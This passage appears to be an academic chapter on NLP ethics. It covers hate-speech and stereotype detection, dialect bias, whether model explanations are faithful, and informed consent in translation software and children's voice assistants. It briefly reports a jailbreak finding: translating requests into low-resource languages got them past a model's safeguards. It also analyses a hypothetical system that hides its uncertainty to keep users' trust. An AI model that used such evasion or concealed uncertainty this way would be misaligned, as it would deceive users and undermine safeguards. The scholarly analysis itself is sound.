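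## Detecting stereotypes and hate speech under the generalisation principle

Filters also make the opposite mistake and leave prejudiced posts up. Prabhumoye and colleagues (2021) give the example of a real comment whose writer likes to imagine the person addressed as a girl, but finds their writing too concise for that. The writer adds that this is nothing against women. The comment contains no slur or threat, but it is a microaggression, a remark that subtly and often unconsciously expresses prejudice against a marginalised group. A hate-speech detector missed it, and a program that rates how favourable a text sounds classed it as positive.

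Their argument against such filters takes up a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A platform uses a filter that reacts to surface wording, in order to detect objectionable posts.
2. If every platform did this, people who write such posts would find other words for the same meaning.
3. The filters would then miss those posts.
4. There would be no point in using the filters, which contradicts the platform's reason for using one.
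5. So using such a filter violates the generalisation principle.
6. So a filter should judge posts by their intent and consequences, and should give reasons for flagging them.

The contradiction is practical, as in the stolen watch example. Step 6 contains two recommendations, and neither follows from step 5 alone. A filter could assess meaning well without producing explanations, or produce fluent explanations for decisions based on matching words. Prabhumoye and colleagues separately argue that explanations would help human moderators decide and provide evidence of a filter's accuracy.

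### Two early attempts to detect implied prejudice

The comment about concise writing comes from Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues (2019), *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild*. They collected 2,934 accounts of microaggressions that people had submitted to a website, most of them about gender or race, and sorted 1,300 into four themes, such as attributing a stereotype to someone. Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 posts and reached moderate agreement, 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the posts and tested on 300 scored an F1 of 44 out of 100. It did best on attributed stereotypes (58) and worst on remarks that treat people as part of an alien group (16).

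That classifier only sorted known microaggressions. To find new ones on Reddit, the researchers asked crowd workers how offensive they found various replies. They expected women and non-binary people to take more offence than men at microaggressions about gender, so they trained one classifier to predict this gap and another to predict offensiveness in general. The two classifiers picked 2,000 posts, and the researchers read the 120 on which the workers' ratings differed most. Thirteen (10.8 per cent) were microaggressions, compared with 6 of 200 random posts (3 per cent). The gap classifier found six of the thirteen, and the general offensiveness classifier found seven.

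In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) tried to make systems state the prejudice a post implies. For example, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified. They gathered 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Three crowd workers per post answered questions such as whether it was offensive, which group it targeted, what it implied about that group, and whether the writer seemed to belong to it. This produced about 150,000 sets of answers, with 34,000 distinct pairs of a group and an implication.

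The researchers then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to give the same answers. It recognised offensive posts fairly well, with an F1 score of 79, but explained them badly. When someone complained about all-female casts but admitted never having noticed films without women, the model found no targeted group. For a post about Hamas winning an election in Gaza, it identified the stereotype that Muslims are terrorists, whereas the annotators had identified the stereotype that Islam promotes controlling governments. It usually wrote the right stereotype only when the post contained similar words, so it also depended on surface wording.

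### Whether evasion makes a filter wrong

The example of the comment about concise writing does not fit step 2. People often commit microaggressions without realising it, and nothing suggests that this writer was trying to get past a filter. The obvious objection is that the filter misses a comment it is meant to catch. This happens even if only one platform uses the filter, so we don't need to imagine every platform using it.

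The argument also lacks the unfairness that makes the generalisation principle persuasive in other cases. A plagiarist relies on other researchers being honest while exempting himself. A platform with a crude filter does not rely on other platforms having better ones, and writers could learn to evade the filter even if only one large platform used it. If they did, the platform would have made a poor choice, but it would not have taken unfair advantage of anyone.

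The generalisation principle would rule out too much if provoking evasion were enough to make a practice wrong. If every household fitted the same cheap lock and burglars learned to open it, nobody would conclude that locking the door had been unethical. A householder could answer that the lock was meant to stop only casual thieves, which it would still do. A platform could likewise say that its filter was meant to remove blatant abuse cheaply, and it might still do so even if the most determined writers rephrased their posts. However, a platform that aims to protect people from prejudice cannot assume that subtler prejudice is milder. Breitfeller and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that the subtlety of microaggressions may cause more stress than open aggression does.

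A filter that gives reasons could also provoke evasion, since a writer who learns why a post was removed also learns what to change. The best reply is that a filter that detects meaning is harder to evade, because the writer would have to change the meaning and so give up the prejudiced claim. This holds only if the filter succeeds. Prabhumoye and colleagues say that "attempting to uncover the deeper meaning" involves no inconsistency, but an attempt that often fails leaves gaps. If every platform used the same imperfect filter, writers could look for those gaps just as they looked for words that the old filter missed.

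Step 2 is also a forecast of how people would behave. Kleingeld's stricter reading of Kant would exclude it, but Kim and colleagues would check it by observation. Researchers could follow people whose hateful posts a platform had removed and see whether they reworded the posts and whether the filter caught the new versions.

Prabhumoye and colleagues cite evidence that filters miss covert prejudice, but none that filters lead writers to express prejudice covertly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a related experiment on chatbots by Yong, Menghini and Bach, in which unsafe requests in English got past a widely used model's safeguards less than 1 per cent of the time. Translating the requests into languages with few digital resources raised this to 79 per cent. Changing the form of a request without changing its meaning can therefore defeat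 a safeguard, but the experiment did not measure how many hateful writers would make the effort to disguise what they write.

### Whose reasons the principle judges

In their other case study, Prabhumoye and colleagues apply the generalisation principle to question-answering systems. A system, G, is unsure of an answer and does not know how it arrived at it, but presents it without a warning. G does so because it believes that the user does not know the answer, and therefore that the user will trust it and not ask for an explanation. If all such systems behaved this way, users would lose trust in them and stop using them, which contradicts G's belief that the user will trust it.

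This argument works better than the one about filters because it has the same structure as the false promise. A guess can pass for knowledge only while people generally trust such answers, and universal guessing would destroy that trust. But the argument rules out hiding uncertainty, not being unable to explain an answer. A system that couldn't explain its answer but warned that it was a guess would not depend on misplaced trust. Prabhumoye and colleagues think that even a near-perfect system should explain itself, because its sources may be wrong, its answers may be ambiguous, and people naturally build trust through explanations. These reasons are sensible, but they don't follow from the generalisation principle.

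The example also treats G as something that believes and decides. The question-answering systems of the time computed a probable answer and had no beliefs about whether users would ask for reasons. As with biased classifiers, judging the people responsible for the system is safer, but they may have different reasons, because one organisation often builds a language model and another decides how to use it.

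Suppose a developer supplies a question-answering system that gives a confidence score with each answer, and a company hides the score so that customers will trust every answer. The developer's plan passes the principle and the company's plan fails, although the software is the same. Another developer might train a system to always answer because the standard tests give no credit for leaving a question unanswered. That reason has nothing to do with users' trust, so the contradiction in G's reasons doesn't apply, even though users receive the same unmarked guesses. The principle can therefore assess an organisation's plan for a system, but not the system itself.

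For filters, steps 1 to 5 concern the platform's reasons for using one. Later in the paper, Prabhumoye and colleagues instead treat the intent and implications of a post as the reasons for flagging it, and suggest that software could extract such pairs of reasons and actions from text. In a related example, software would extract a police officer's reasons for a decision at a traffic stop, then compare the reasons and decision with a list of pairs that people had chosen as acceptable. But then the people who write the list make the moral judgement, and nobody needs to ask what would happen if everyone acted on those reasons.

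Many research systems have no deployer whose reasons we could judge. *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?* (Wong, 2024) reviewed 48 hate-speech systems published between 2016 and 2020 and found that 46 showed no evidence of accountability, such as ethical approval or the involvement of affected people in the design. The most cited paper on the subject had 2,861 citations in Google Scholar but only two in a large database of policy documents. A researcher who builds a word-matching filter to improve a benchmark score can succeed even if hateful writers evade it, so the evasion argument does not apply to the researcher's plan.

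### The speakers whom filters wrongly flag

The argument from evasion covers only people who write objectionable posts. It leaves out people who write harmless posts in a dialect that filters misclassify. The two 2019 studies on African American English show how often this happens.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets, then ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose language resembled that of mostly Black or mostly white neighbourhoods. One classifier marked 17.3 per cent of the first group's tweets as offensive and 6.5 per cent of the second group's. Another marked 17.8 and 8.0 per cent as abusive. Almost all the other comparisons showed a gap in the same direction. The gap usually shrank but persisted when the researchers compared only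 tweets containing the same potentially offensive word. These tweets had no labels, so the study could not directly count the classifiers' mistakes.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) measured how often classifiers wrongly flag tweets in African American English. Among tweets that labellers had judged inoffensive, their classifier marked 46.3 per cent of those in African American English as offensive, against 9.0 per cent of those in English typical of white users. A second classifier, trained on different data, wrongly marked 26.0 and 4.5 per cent as abusive, respectively. A public tool that scores toxicity gave "I saw him yesterday" 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 per cent, though speakers of the dialect understand the second as a harmless way of saying the same thing.

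Their labelling experiment used 1,351 tweets. Crowd workers who received no information about dialect said that 42.5 per cent of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1 per cent when the instructions drew attention to the dialect, and to 30.1 per cent when they also asked workers to consider the writer's likely race. If labellers had called many harmless tweets offensive, the true rates of wrongful flags were higher than the researchers measured.

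If every platform used such a filter, it would still serve its purpose of catching abuse, and speakers of the dialect would have nowhere else to go. Some would probably start writing in standard English to keep their posts up. The filter would then wrongly flag fewer posts and look more accurate, because the people it had wronged had changed how they wrote. The evasion argument counts against a filter that hateful writers adapt to, but adaptation by dialect speakers helps the platform achieve its purpose. To condemn this filter, a Kantian would have to appeal to contradiction in the will or the Formula of Humanity.

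The advice to judge posts by intent would still help these speakers, since someone who says "his ass" for "him" does not intend an insult. But a filter often needs information about the speaker to determine intent. Sap and colleagues conclude that text alone does not determine offensiveness, because a community may reclaim a slur that still offends when outsiders use it. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which might come from an adult stranger grooming a child or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. In their 2019 paper, the Carnegie Mellon researchers wanted classifiers to ignore who they were evaluating, but a filter that follows this rule cannot distinguish the stranger from the sibling.

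Sabadin and colleagues argue that wrongful flags and missed harm both occur because filters judge a message by how it looks rather than what it does. This argument supports step 6 better than the evasion argument does, because it covers the harm to both groups and doesn't depend on a forecast. They also warn against fixing only one of the two errors. Making a filter less sensitive to a dialect reduces wrongful flags but leaves speakers of that dialect less protected from abuse.

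### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Stereotype detection is a younger field than hate-speech detection. In *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025) narrowed more than 6,000 search results to about 140 papers on the subject. They distinguish hate speech, which is usually openly hostile, from stereotypes, which can be implicit and can even sound like praise, as in "Asian people are good at math". They hope that early detection could keep prejudice from growing into hatred and violence, but their survey does not test this.

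Current systems recognise open hatred well. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) reports accuracies from 89.7 to 93.2 per cent on posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, and attributes the high accuracy to how explicit the posts are. The model that did best on Stormfront reached 75.7 per cent accuracy on another collection, but its F1 score averaged over the categories was only 0.48.

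Implied prejudice remains harder to detect. For Bangla, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites 2024 research in which general language models had F1 scores of around 0.70 on implicit hate speech, and it recommends a smaller model trained on Bangla text. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports better results when a system consults "community agents" before it judges a post. The system still misjudges some implicit stereotypes that readers can interpret only with wider social and political knowledge.

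Researchers now have more data on implied meaning. *When to Invoke* (2026) uses one collection of 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets, each paired with a statement of what it implies, and another of about 274,000 machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups. The 2019 collection of implied stereotypes is still in use, and *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) tests its method on it. One of that paper's own examples is a remark that a player's skill was to be expected from a cotton picker, which praises the player and contains no word that is harmful by itself.

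Larger models have not removed the differences between languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on pairs of harmful and harmless messages that look alike. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, propose that systems which recognise harmful behaviour would serve languages more equally, but they acknowledge that they have not tested this.

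Dialect bias persists in recent language models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 20 pairs of messages with the same content, each with one version in standard English and one in African American English. Eighteen models called the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. Every model also judged those versions angry more often. The experiment used few messages, but the matched pairs rule out differences in content as the explanation.

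### Whether explanations give a model's actual grounds

Today's language models can explain a flag far more fluently than GPT-2 could. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated a system's explanations of hate speech at around 4 out of 5 or higher in English and French, and lower in Greek. Some explanations exaggerated how toxic a post was, and others gave reasons for mistaken flags. The annotators judged how well an explanation showed why the text was hate speech, which is different from faithfulness, or whether the explanation showed why the model had flagged the text.

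Prabhumoye and colleagues object to question-answering systems that produce an answer first and an explanation afterwards, because the reasoning should inform the answer. Yet the model they recommend as a step forward for objectionable content has the same flaw. The GPT-2 model that Sap and colleagues trained for *Social Bias Frames* always generates its verdict on offensiveness before the implied stereotype, so the stereotype cannot inform the verdict. A variant that could use the finished text to revise its verdicts improved the results only slightly.

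Putting the explanation first would not be enough, since a model can base its verdict on something other than the reasoning it writes out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use indirect tests of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. In *HateXScore* (2026), the open model with the best overall reasoning score on a set of implicitly hateful posts scored only moderately well when tested on whether the passages it quoted had affected its verdict. Törnberg adds, without giving figures, that models asked to justify their labels rarely acknowledge the influence of names or dialect.

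An unfaithful explanation is useless for applying the generalisation principle to a model. Kim and colleagues say that an agent's reasons are the ones it consciously puts forward as sufficient for the act, not the psychological motives behind it. If we applied this definition to a model without checking that its explanations were faithful, a filter whose output depended on dialect could pass if its explanation gave an acceptable but false reason, much as a thief could pass by misdescribing his plan.

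A human moderator can avoid this problem by treating the model's explanation as a claim about the post and checking it. If a model flags a comment as implying that women cannot write concisely, the moderator can reread the comment and, if they agree, remove it for that reason, whatever led the model to flag it. The platform can then honestly give the writer that reason, because it is the moderator's own. This doesn't help when a platform removes posts automatically. It also wouldn't reveal that a filter flags one dialect more readily than another, because a moderator who reads one post at a time may find each explanation plausible.

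## Informed consent and the users of language systems

A platform may remove a post by a writer who never wanted a filter, but translation systems and voice assistants serve people who have chosen to use them. Prabhumoye and colleagues judge the systems people choose to use by whether they respect autonomy, and so by whether people have given informed consent to what the system does.

### The conditions of valid consent

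The 2021 paper takes its definition from Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, who builds on work by the philosopher John Kleinig. Suppose that A wants to do X to B, and that X would normally infringe B's right to govern herself. B gives informed consent when two conditions hold:

1. B knows enough of the relevant facts to understand what X is and what will probably follow from it.
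2. On the basis of this information, B *herself* decides to let A do X.

Pugh explains consent as the waiver of a right. A patient has a right not to be injected and the power to waive it for a particular injection. A nurse who injects her without this waiver wrongs her. The waiver permits the injection but doesn't create a duty to give it, and there may be other reasons not to, such as harm to someone else.

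Bioethicists usually require more than the two conditions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informed Consent* treats the phrase as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. Coercion, deception and manipulation make consent involuntary. Capacity, or competence, is the ability to understand and decide, which a patient in a coma lacks. People can also change their minds, so a patient's refusal counts even if he has agreed several times before. It counts even when it rests on a mistake. Doctors may not force an operation on a competent adult who has misunderstood the facts, although the same misunderstanding could invalidate his consent.

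How much B must know is harder to say. Pugh describes two standards in the law of England and Wales. A doctor avoids a charge of battery by telling the patient "in broad terms" what the procedure is. To avoid a charge of negligence, the doctor must also disclose material information about risks and alternatives. Under the *Montgomery* ruling of 2015, information is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. Almost everyone who uses translation software knows in broad terms what it does, so the difficult cases concern finer details. The materiality test is a sensible way to decide which of those details users must know.

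Consent can be implied. Prabhumoye and colleagues accept implied consent to routine medical care, since people who wanted no treatment at all would not visit a doctor. They expect explicit consent to risky or experimental procedures. They consider implied consent necessary for ordinary social life, but think it can undermine autonomy when nobody has explicitly told the person the facts and the person's reasonable expectations turn out to be wrong.

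### Hooker's autonomy principle

Hooker and his colleagues have a different principle of autonomy, which they derive from the same idea as the generalisation principle. As Kim and colleagues put it, you should not adopt an action plan that you are rationally bound to believe is inconsistent with another agent's ethical action plan, unless that agent gives informed consent. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* also allows implied consent. A driver who wedges into a stream of traffic interferes with other drivers' plans, but where everyone drives this way, the other drivers may implicitly consent to it.

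Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that I have certain reasons for stopping you from carrying out your plan.
2. If those reasons justify what I do, they would also justify your doing it to me, since the force of reasons does not depend on who has them.
3. So I endorse the violation of my own autonomy in such a case.
4. I am then deciding not to do what I decide to do, which is a contradiction.

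The last step needs more support. I can accept that you would be justified in stopping me without deciding to be stopped, just as a barrister can accept that her opponent has good reason to argue against her. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, argue that whoever acts on a reason makes a rule for all agents, and that a set of such rules is rational only if no rule interferes with another. This avoids the odd idea of deciding against one's own decision, but it assumes that rational rules never bring people into conflict, whereas a chess teacher can sensibly advise both players to play for a win even though they can't both succeed.

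Kim and colleagues also define when two plans are consistent. Agent *a* plans to do A₁ for reasons C₁, and agent *b* plans to do A₂ for reasons C₂. The plans are consistent when

◇ₐ P(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬□ₐ P(C₁ ∧ C₂)

Here ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and □ₐ means that *a* is rationally bound to believe what follows. The other symbols mean the same as in the generalisation principle. So either *a* can rationally believe that both acts are possible together, or *a* need not believe that both sets of reasons could apply at once.

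For example, you want to catch a bus and plan to cross the road if no cars are coming. You start to cross without noticing a car, and I pull you back. I have used force, but I have not violated your autonomy, because your plan to cross applies only when the road is clear and my plan to stop you applies only when a car is coming. If I pulled you back from an empty road, I would violate your autonomy. Consent works the same way. If you have agreed that I may stop you in certain circumstances, your plan contains an exception for them, so stopping you then does not interfere with it.

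This account of consent depends heavily on which conditions we write into a plan. A robber could say that his victim planned to walk home with her wallet provided that nobody took it, so the robbery didn't interfere with her plan. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that whether coercion violates autonomy depends on how one formulates the plans. The generalisation principle has the same weakness.

Hooker's principle protects plans of action, while bioethics protects a person's body and private life whether or not the person has plans for them. Hooker and Kim discuss a machine that reminds a patient to take a drug at a set time, for a small gain in comfort, and the patient declines. Anderson and Anderson had concluded that the machine would violate her autonomy by reporting her refusal to a supervisor. Hooker and Kim disagree, because wanting the supervisor not to know is a preference, not an action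 plan. The report would violate her autonomy only if it made her lose privileges that she planned to use. Even then, the institution could make the report if she had consented to a rule allowing it. She would have to understand the rule, preferably from a conversation rather than "a sheaf of papers to sign", and have realistic alternatives to agreeing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that counts against an account based on action. A surgeon takes advantage of a patient's anaesthesia to perform an experimental intervention. The patient is doing nothing at the time, so the surgeon thwarts no action, yet this is a gross violation of informed consent. Under Hooker's principle, the surgeon acts wrongly only if the intervention interferes with something the patient plans to do later.

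The principle also protects only *ethical* plans, and Kim and colleagues count a plan as unethical if it fails to maximise utility. Taken literally, the principle would not protect a patient's refusal of a treatment that would do more good than harm. Bioethicists defend informed consent partly to protect such refusals, for instance when a Jehovah's Witness declines a blood transfusion. The bioethical duty therefore better protects users whose choices a system's designers consider unwise.

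### Software that speaks for its user

Prabhumoye and colleagues apply the bioethical version to translation. Normally only you may speak for yourself. When you hire an interpreter, you let someone else represent you, perhaps under a formal contract if much is at stake, and otherwise on trust. An interpreter who can't translate a sentence faithfully should tell you before departing from it. Similarly, when you use translation software, you implicitly consent to it representing you, on the assumption that it will change the language but not the meaning. If that assumption is false, your consent doesn't cover the message the other person receives. The software should therefore tell you about outright failures and about ambiguities that could change your message.

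Suppose an English speaker uses translation software to write to a Japanese schoolteacher, addressing her as "Ms". The rough Japanese equivalent is the ending "-san", but this would be disrespectful to a teacher, who should be addressed with "-sensei". The English title does not make this distinction. If the software cannot reasonably infer that the recipient is a teacher and guesses wrongly, the user insults her in a language the user cannot read. Similarly, Hindi has different words for a maternal and a paternal aunt, so the software should ask someone translating "my aunt" from English which one they mean.

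A translator can replace an idiom with a similar one, explain it in plain words or leave it out, and can compensate by adding an idiom elsewhere. The choice affects tone, and the right one depends on what the user is trying to do. A matching idiom keeps a chat friendly, but a plain paraphrase is safer in a business negotiation. Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that text software could offer several versions and explain the implications of each. Speech software could ask the speaker a question or add a caution for the listener. If no translation reaches a reasonable level of confidence, the software could ask the user to rephrase.

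A company might reply that a general warning about errors is enough, and Hooker's principle gives this reply some support. Kim and colleagues extend the principle to cases such as throwing a bomb into a crowd, where the thrower knows that he will interfere with somebody's plans but not whose. A company whose software translates for millions of people likewise knows that the software will mistranslate some of their messages. On its own, the extended principle would rule out every imperfect product, but Kim and colleagues accept interference when people have given informed consent to the risk of it. Still, a general warning applies equally to every message, so it doesn't help a user decide which ones to check. The ambiguity of "-san" meets the test of materiality because she would want to know about it. If the software can detect the ambiguity, the company has little excuse for not telling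 her.

The argument also depends on users expecting more than they get. As evidence, Prabhumoye and colleagues cite Heinisch and Lušicky's 2019 case study, *User expectations towards machine translation*. In the study, 45 per cent of participants said they expected to be able to use machine translations without editing, but the output did not meet this expectation. While 6 per cent expected the output to be useless, 28 per cent judged it useless after reading it.

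These figures support the argument only in part. The participants were novice translators, who may expect different things from people who speak only one language. The figures also concern the general quality of translations in 2019, not ambiguity. A reader who finds a translation useless at least knows that something is wrong, but a fluent translation with the wrong honorific gives no such sign. Better software could therefore make this kind of mistake harder to notice.

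### Choosing a gender for someone else's sentence

The same argument applies to gender bias. The Turkish sentence "O bir doktor" means that someone is a doctor, and its pronoun "o" can refer to a man or a woman. English translations normally use "he" or "she". Software that has learned from texts in which most doctors are men is likely to write "He is a doctor". If the user was talking about her sister, she has now said something false, and if she doesn't read English she cannot find out.

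As with the Hindi aunt, the target language requires a distinction that the original does not make, and the remedies are similar. In 2018, Google Translate began to show both feminine and masculine versions of some short sentences like this one. A chatbot can also ask the user who the doctor is and use the answer in its translation. Either way, the software has to detect that the original does not specify the doctor's gender.

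Prabhumoye and colleagues require the software to inform the user only if it "cannot reasonably infer" the answer, so it matters which inferences are reasonable. If an earlier sentence says that the doctor is the user's sister, the software can infer "she" from what the user wrote. If it infers "he" because most doctors in its training data are men, it relies on an expectation about a group instead of what the user wrote. This inference may often be correct, but it is the stereotype that bias researchers object to. A company could therefore follow the advice about ambiguity and still build a biased translator by counting the stereotype as reasonable.

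Respect for the user's autonomy does not by itself rule out a stereotyped default. Suppose 100 users each write about a doctor, and 70 of the doctors are men. Translation software that always writes "he" misrepresents 30 users. Software that chooses at random misrepresents about 50, of whom 35 were writing about men and 15 about women. If misrepresenting users were the only wrong, the stereotyped default would be better than the random one. Someone who thinks it worse must be objecting to something else, perhaps that all 30 errors concern women, or that millions of translations repeat the idea that doctors are men. The argument from consent is a good reason to ask the user, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with a stereotype when nobody asks.

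Asking the user helps less with the problem that Hovy and colleagues identified in 2020, that commercial translation makes users sound older and more male. In the doctor's case, the software could ask about one pronoun, but an impression of age or gender can come from many small word choices, none of which is a mistake. The user could hardly approve them one by one, and if she doesn't know the language, she couldn't judge them anyway.

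It is also less clear that a woman has lost anything she had a right to decide when translation software makes her sound male. A woman who speaks through a male interpreter also sounds male, but her listeners can see the interpreter and allow for him. Someone who reads a translated email may not know that software translated it, and may form a false impression of the writer. Telling the reader that the email was translated by software would remove part of this problem without requiring a discussion of word choice.

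Prabhumoye and colleagues point to research on personalised translation, which is meant to preserve characteristics of the author. But software can make a young woman sound like a young woman only if it has or infers her age and gender. Using this information would also require her consent, and the software might give her a stereotypical young woman's voice instead of her own. Letting users choose a formal or informal style would be less intrusive, though it would not necessarily stop the software from making them sound older and more male.

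### Children and voice assistants

Parents usually decide whom a young child may talk to, and will permit a teacher but not a stranger. Prabhumoye and colleagues argue that parents who buy a voice assistant implicitly consent to their children talking to it, but may not know what they are consenting to. An adult may see the device as just another computer, but according to a 2017 study by Druga and colleagues that the paper cites, a seven-year-old might see it as "more capable of feelings and giving answers". People have thousands of years of experience with one another, but researchers have had only about half a century to learn how people interact with machines.

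Prabhumoye and colleagues want companies to tell parents explicitly that children may regard an assistant as a person. They also propose a "kids mode", in which the device takes into account that it is talking to a child, and parents control its topics, sources and language, for example by choosing science and polite language. They ask researchers to work out what social role such a device has, and how it is like a person or a machine.

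Their own comparison with medicine supports a stricter conclusion. They accept implied consent for routine treatment but require explicit consent for experimental procedures. If the effects on children are as poorly understood as they say, a talking toy is closer to an experimental procedure, and buying it should not count as consent to those effects. The company can still tell buyers that the effects are unknown.

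In a footnote, the authors admit that a parent's choice for a child is strictly *heteronomy*, or government by another, but say that the example fits the spirit of respect for autonomy. The difficulty is more serious than a footnote suggests, because the second condition of informed consent requires B herself to decide, and if B is the child, she has not decided. One could answer that the right belongs to the parents, who may bring up their children without interference from companies. The kids mode would then respect the parents' autonomy, but the principle would not settle how far they may use the mode to keep a fourteen-year-old from topics that matter to her.

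In bioethics, Pugh distinguishes valid consent from assent, which people can give or withhold even if they lack the capacity to consent. Assent does not authorise a treatment, but it gives them a say suited to their abilities. A seven-year-old cannot assess how a device will affect her development, but she can say that she doesn't want it in her bedroom, and her parents and the manufacturer should give her objection some weight.

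Another approach is to presume consent by asking whether the child would later approve. Pugh, discussing genetic changes to embryos, objects that an intervention may shape the values by which the person later judges it. Similarly, an adult who grew up confiding in a device every day might approve of it because of that upbringing. Pugh prefers to keep open the options that the future adult will have some reason to want, whatever she comes to value. Designers could follow this advice by ensuring that an assistant doesn't discourage children from turning to other people, even if both parent and child would be happy with one that did.

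### How much disclosure can achieve

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has raised a more basic objection to relying on informed consent. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) argues that we consent to an action only under some description. Consent to one description does not extend to everything that it implies or causes, because we may not see the connection. *Some limits of informed consent* gives an example from Alder Hey, an English hospital, where some parents consented to the removal of tissue and then objected that they had not consented to the removal of organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill thinks that the parents were logically right.

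On this view, someone who consents to a translation has not consented to "he" or to "-san", which supports Prabhumoye and colleagues' complaint about implied consent. But the view also counts against their remedy, because a user who chooses "-sensei" has not consented to the verb endings or to the connotations of every other word, and software could keep adding details indefinitely. *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007) concludes that consent cannot be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. A defender of disclosure can accept this and ask for consent only to what is material. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves the company to judge what matters to its users.

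O'Neill is also suspicious of implied consent. If silence counts as consent, people will seem to have consented to everything they did not refuse. They may have stayed silent because they didn't notice, were tired, or thought they had no choice. Someone who keeps using a translation system that has misrepresented her may not know that it has. But even buying a train ticket relies on some tacit understanding, and O'Neill accepts such everyday transactions when all the parties know what they involve. A fair compromise would be to let a company rely on implied consent only while it has no reason to think that its users' expectations are false. A company whose own tests show that its software renders most doctors as men would then have to tell its users.

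If a system asks about every ambiguity, and one in four sentences of a 40-sentence letter contains one, the user must answer ten questions before she can send it. She may soon accept the first option every time. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, describes a similar problem with privacy. In 1967, Alan Westin set out the doctrine of "notice and choice", under which companies disclose what they do with people's information and ask for agreement. The doctrine spread because it is easy to implement, but users cannot work out how companies will combine and share their data, and they accept terms that they have no power to negotiate. Singh wants software to obtain consent that is "explicit yet not tedious".

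O'Neill suggests giving people a limited amount of accurate information, with easy ways to get more and to withdraw their consent. Translation software could underline each word whose translation is uncertain and show the alternatives to anyone who selects it. Most users would check only the messages that mattered to them. Withdrawing consent is harder, because a user can correct a message before sending it but cannot take back "-san" once the teacher has read it, just as a patient cannot reverse the removal of an appendix.

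O'Neill recommends this design because she thinks the purpose of consent is to assure people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. The purpose cannot be to protect autonomy, she argues, because consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices just as much as independent ones. Which purpose consent serves affects how much a company must do. A company that displays a clear, accurate warning has deceived nobody, even if it then learns that most users still think its translations need no checking. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that a doctor who has given an excellent explanation should still try again if the patient has misunderstood a crucial risk, and that the aim of preventing abuse does not account for this duty.

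Some philosophers argue that a person who could easily have understood, but didn't try, had enough opportunity to give informed consent. This may be fair to a patient who ignored a simple explanation, but it is less fair to users who did not read long terms of service, which are seldom simple. When most users misunderstand a warning, individual carelessness is an unlikely explanation, and the company should rewrite the warning.

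*Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts O'Neill's criticism of the usual appeals to autonomy but argues that her replacement principle cannot explain why coercion is wrong. It proposes a return to respect for persons as ends in themselves and a liberal commitment to letting individuals make certain kinds of decisions for themselves. What to say in your own name is plausibly one such decision. On this view, the translation case doesn't depend on users' choices being especially independent or well considered.

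Consent must also be voluntary, and many users have few alternatives. A migrant who needs to speak to a landlord and cannot afford an interpreter will use whatever free software there is. Need makes consent involuntary only when someone creates or exploits it, though Hooker and Kim's demand for realistic options might seem to invalidate the migrant's consent. A patient with appendicitis also has no good alternative to surgery, and we don't usually conclude that she cannot consent to it. The migrant's need does strengthen her claim to accurate information, since going without a translation could harm her more than it would a tourist.

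### People who never agreed

A user can waive only her own rights, but her messages also affect other people. Singh gives the example of software that posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice's consent is not enough, because the picture also shows them. Singh thinks that, ideally, everyone an action might adversely affect should consent to it.

In translation, these other people include the recipient and anyone the message mentions. A Turkish speaker might not mind if an English translation calls her doctor "he", but the doctor, a woman, might mind a great deal, especially in a newspaper article about her work. Asking the user solves this problem only if she knows the right answer and cares about it. The Japanese teacher's case is different because, if the user understands the options and deliberately chooses "-san", the insult is the user's own and the software has conveyed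 it faithfully.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, since nobody could complain to a friend about a colleague without asking the colleague. O'Neill notes that patients routinely tell doctors about their relatives' illnesses without the relatives' consent, and concludes that informed consent cannot be necessary for all ethical medical practice. Consent is not always sufficient either. We may think a surgeon does wrong by performing an unnecessarily risky operation even if the patient has agreed. So what the translator owes the woman doctor must come from some other duty, such as a duty not to misrepresent or demean her.

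A user's choice cannot justify a default setting, because the default determines what the software writes when nobody has made a choice. O'Neill makes a similar point about public health, where a single standard of water purity has to serve everyone. For genetic databases, O'Neill proposes that the public first approve the system for collecting and using data, and that individuals then consent to particular uses within it. They also need simple ways to check that the system does what they agreed to.

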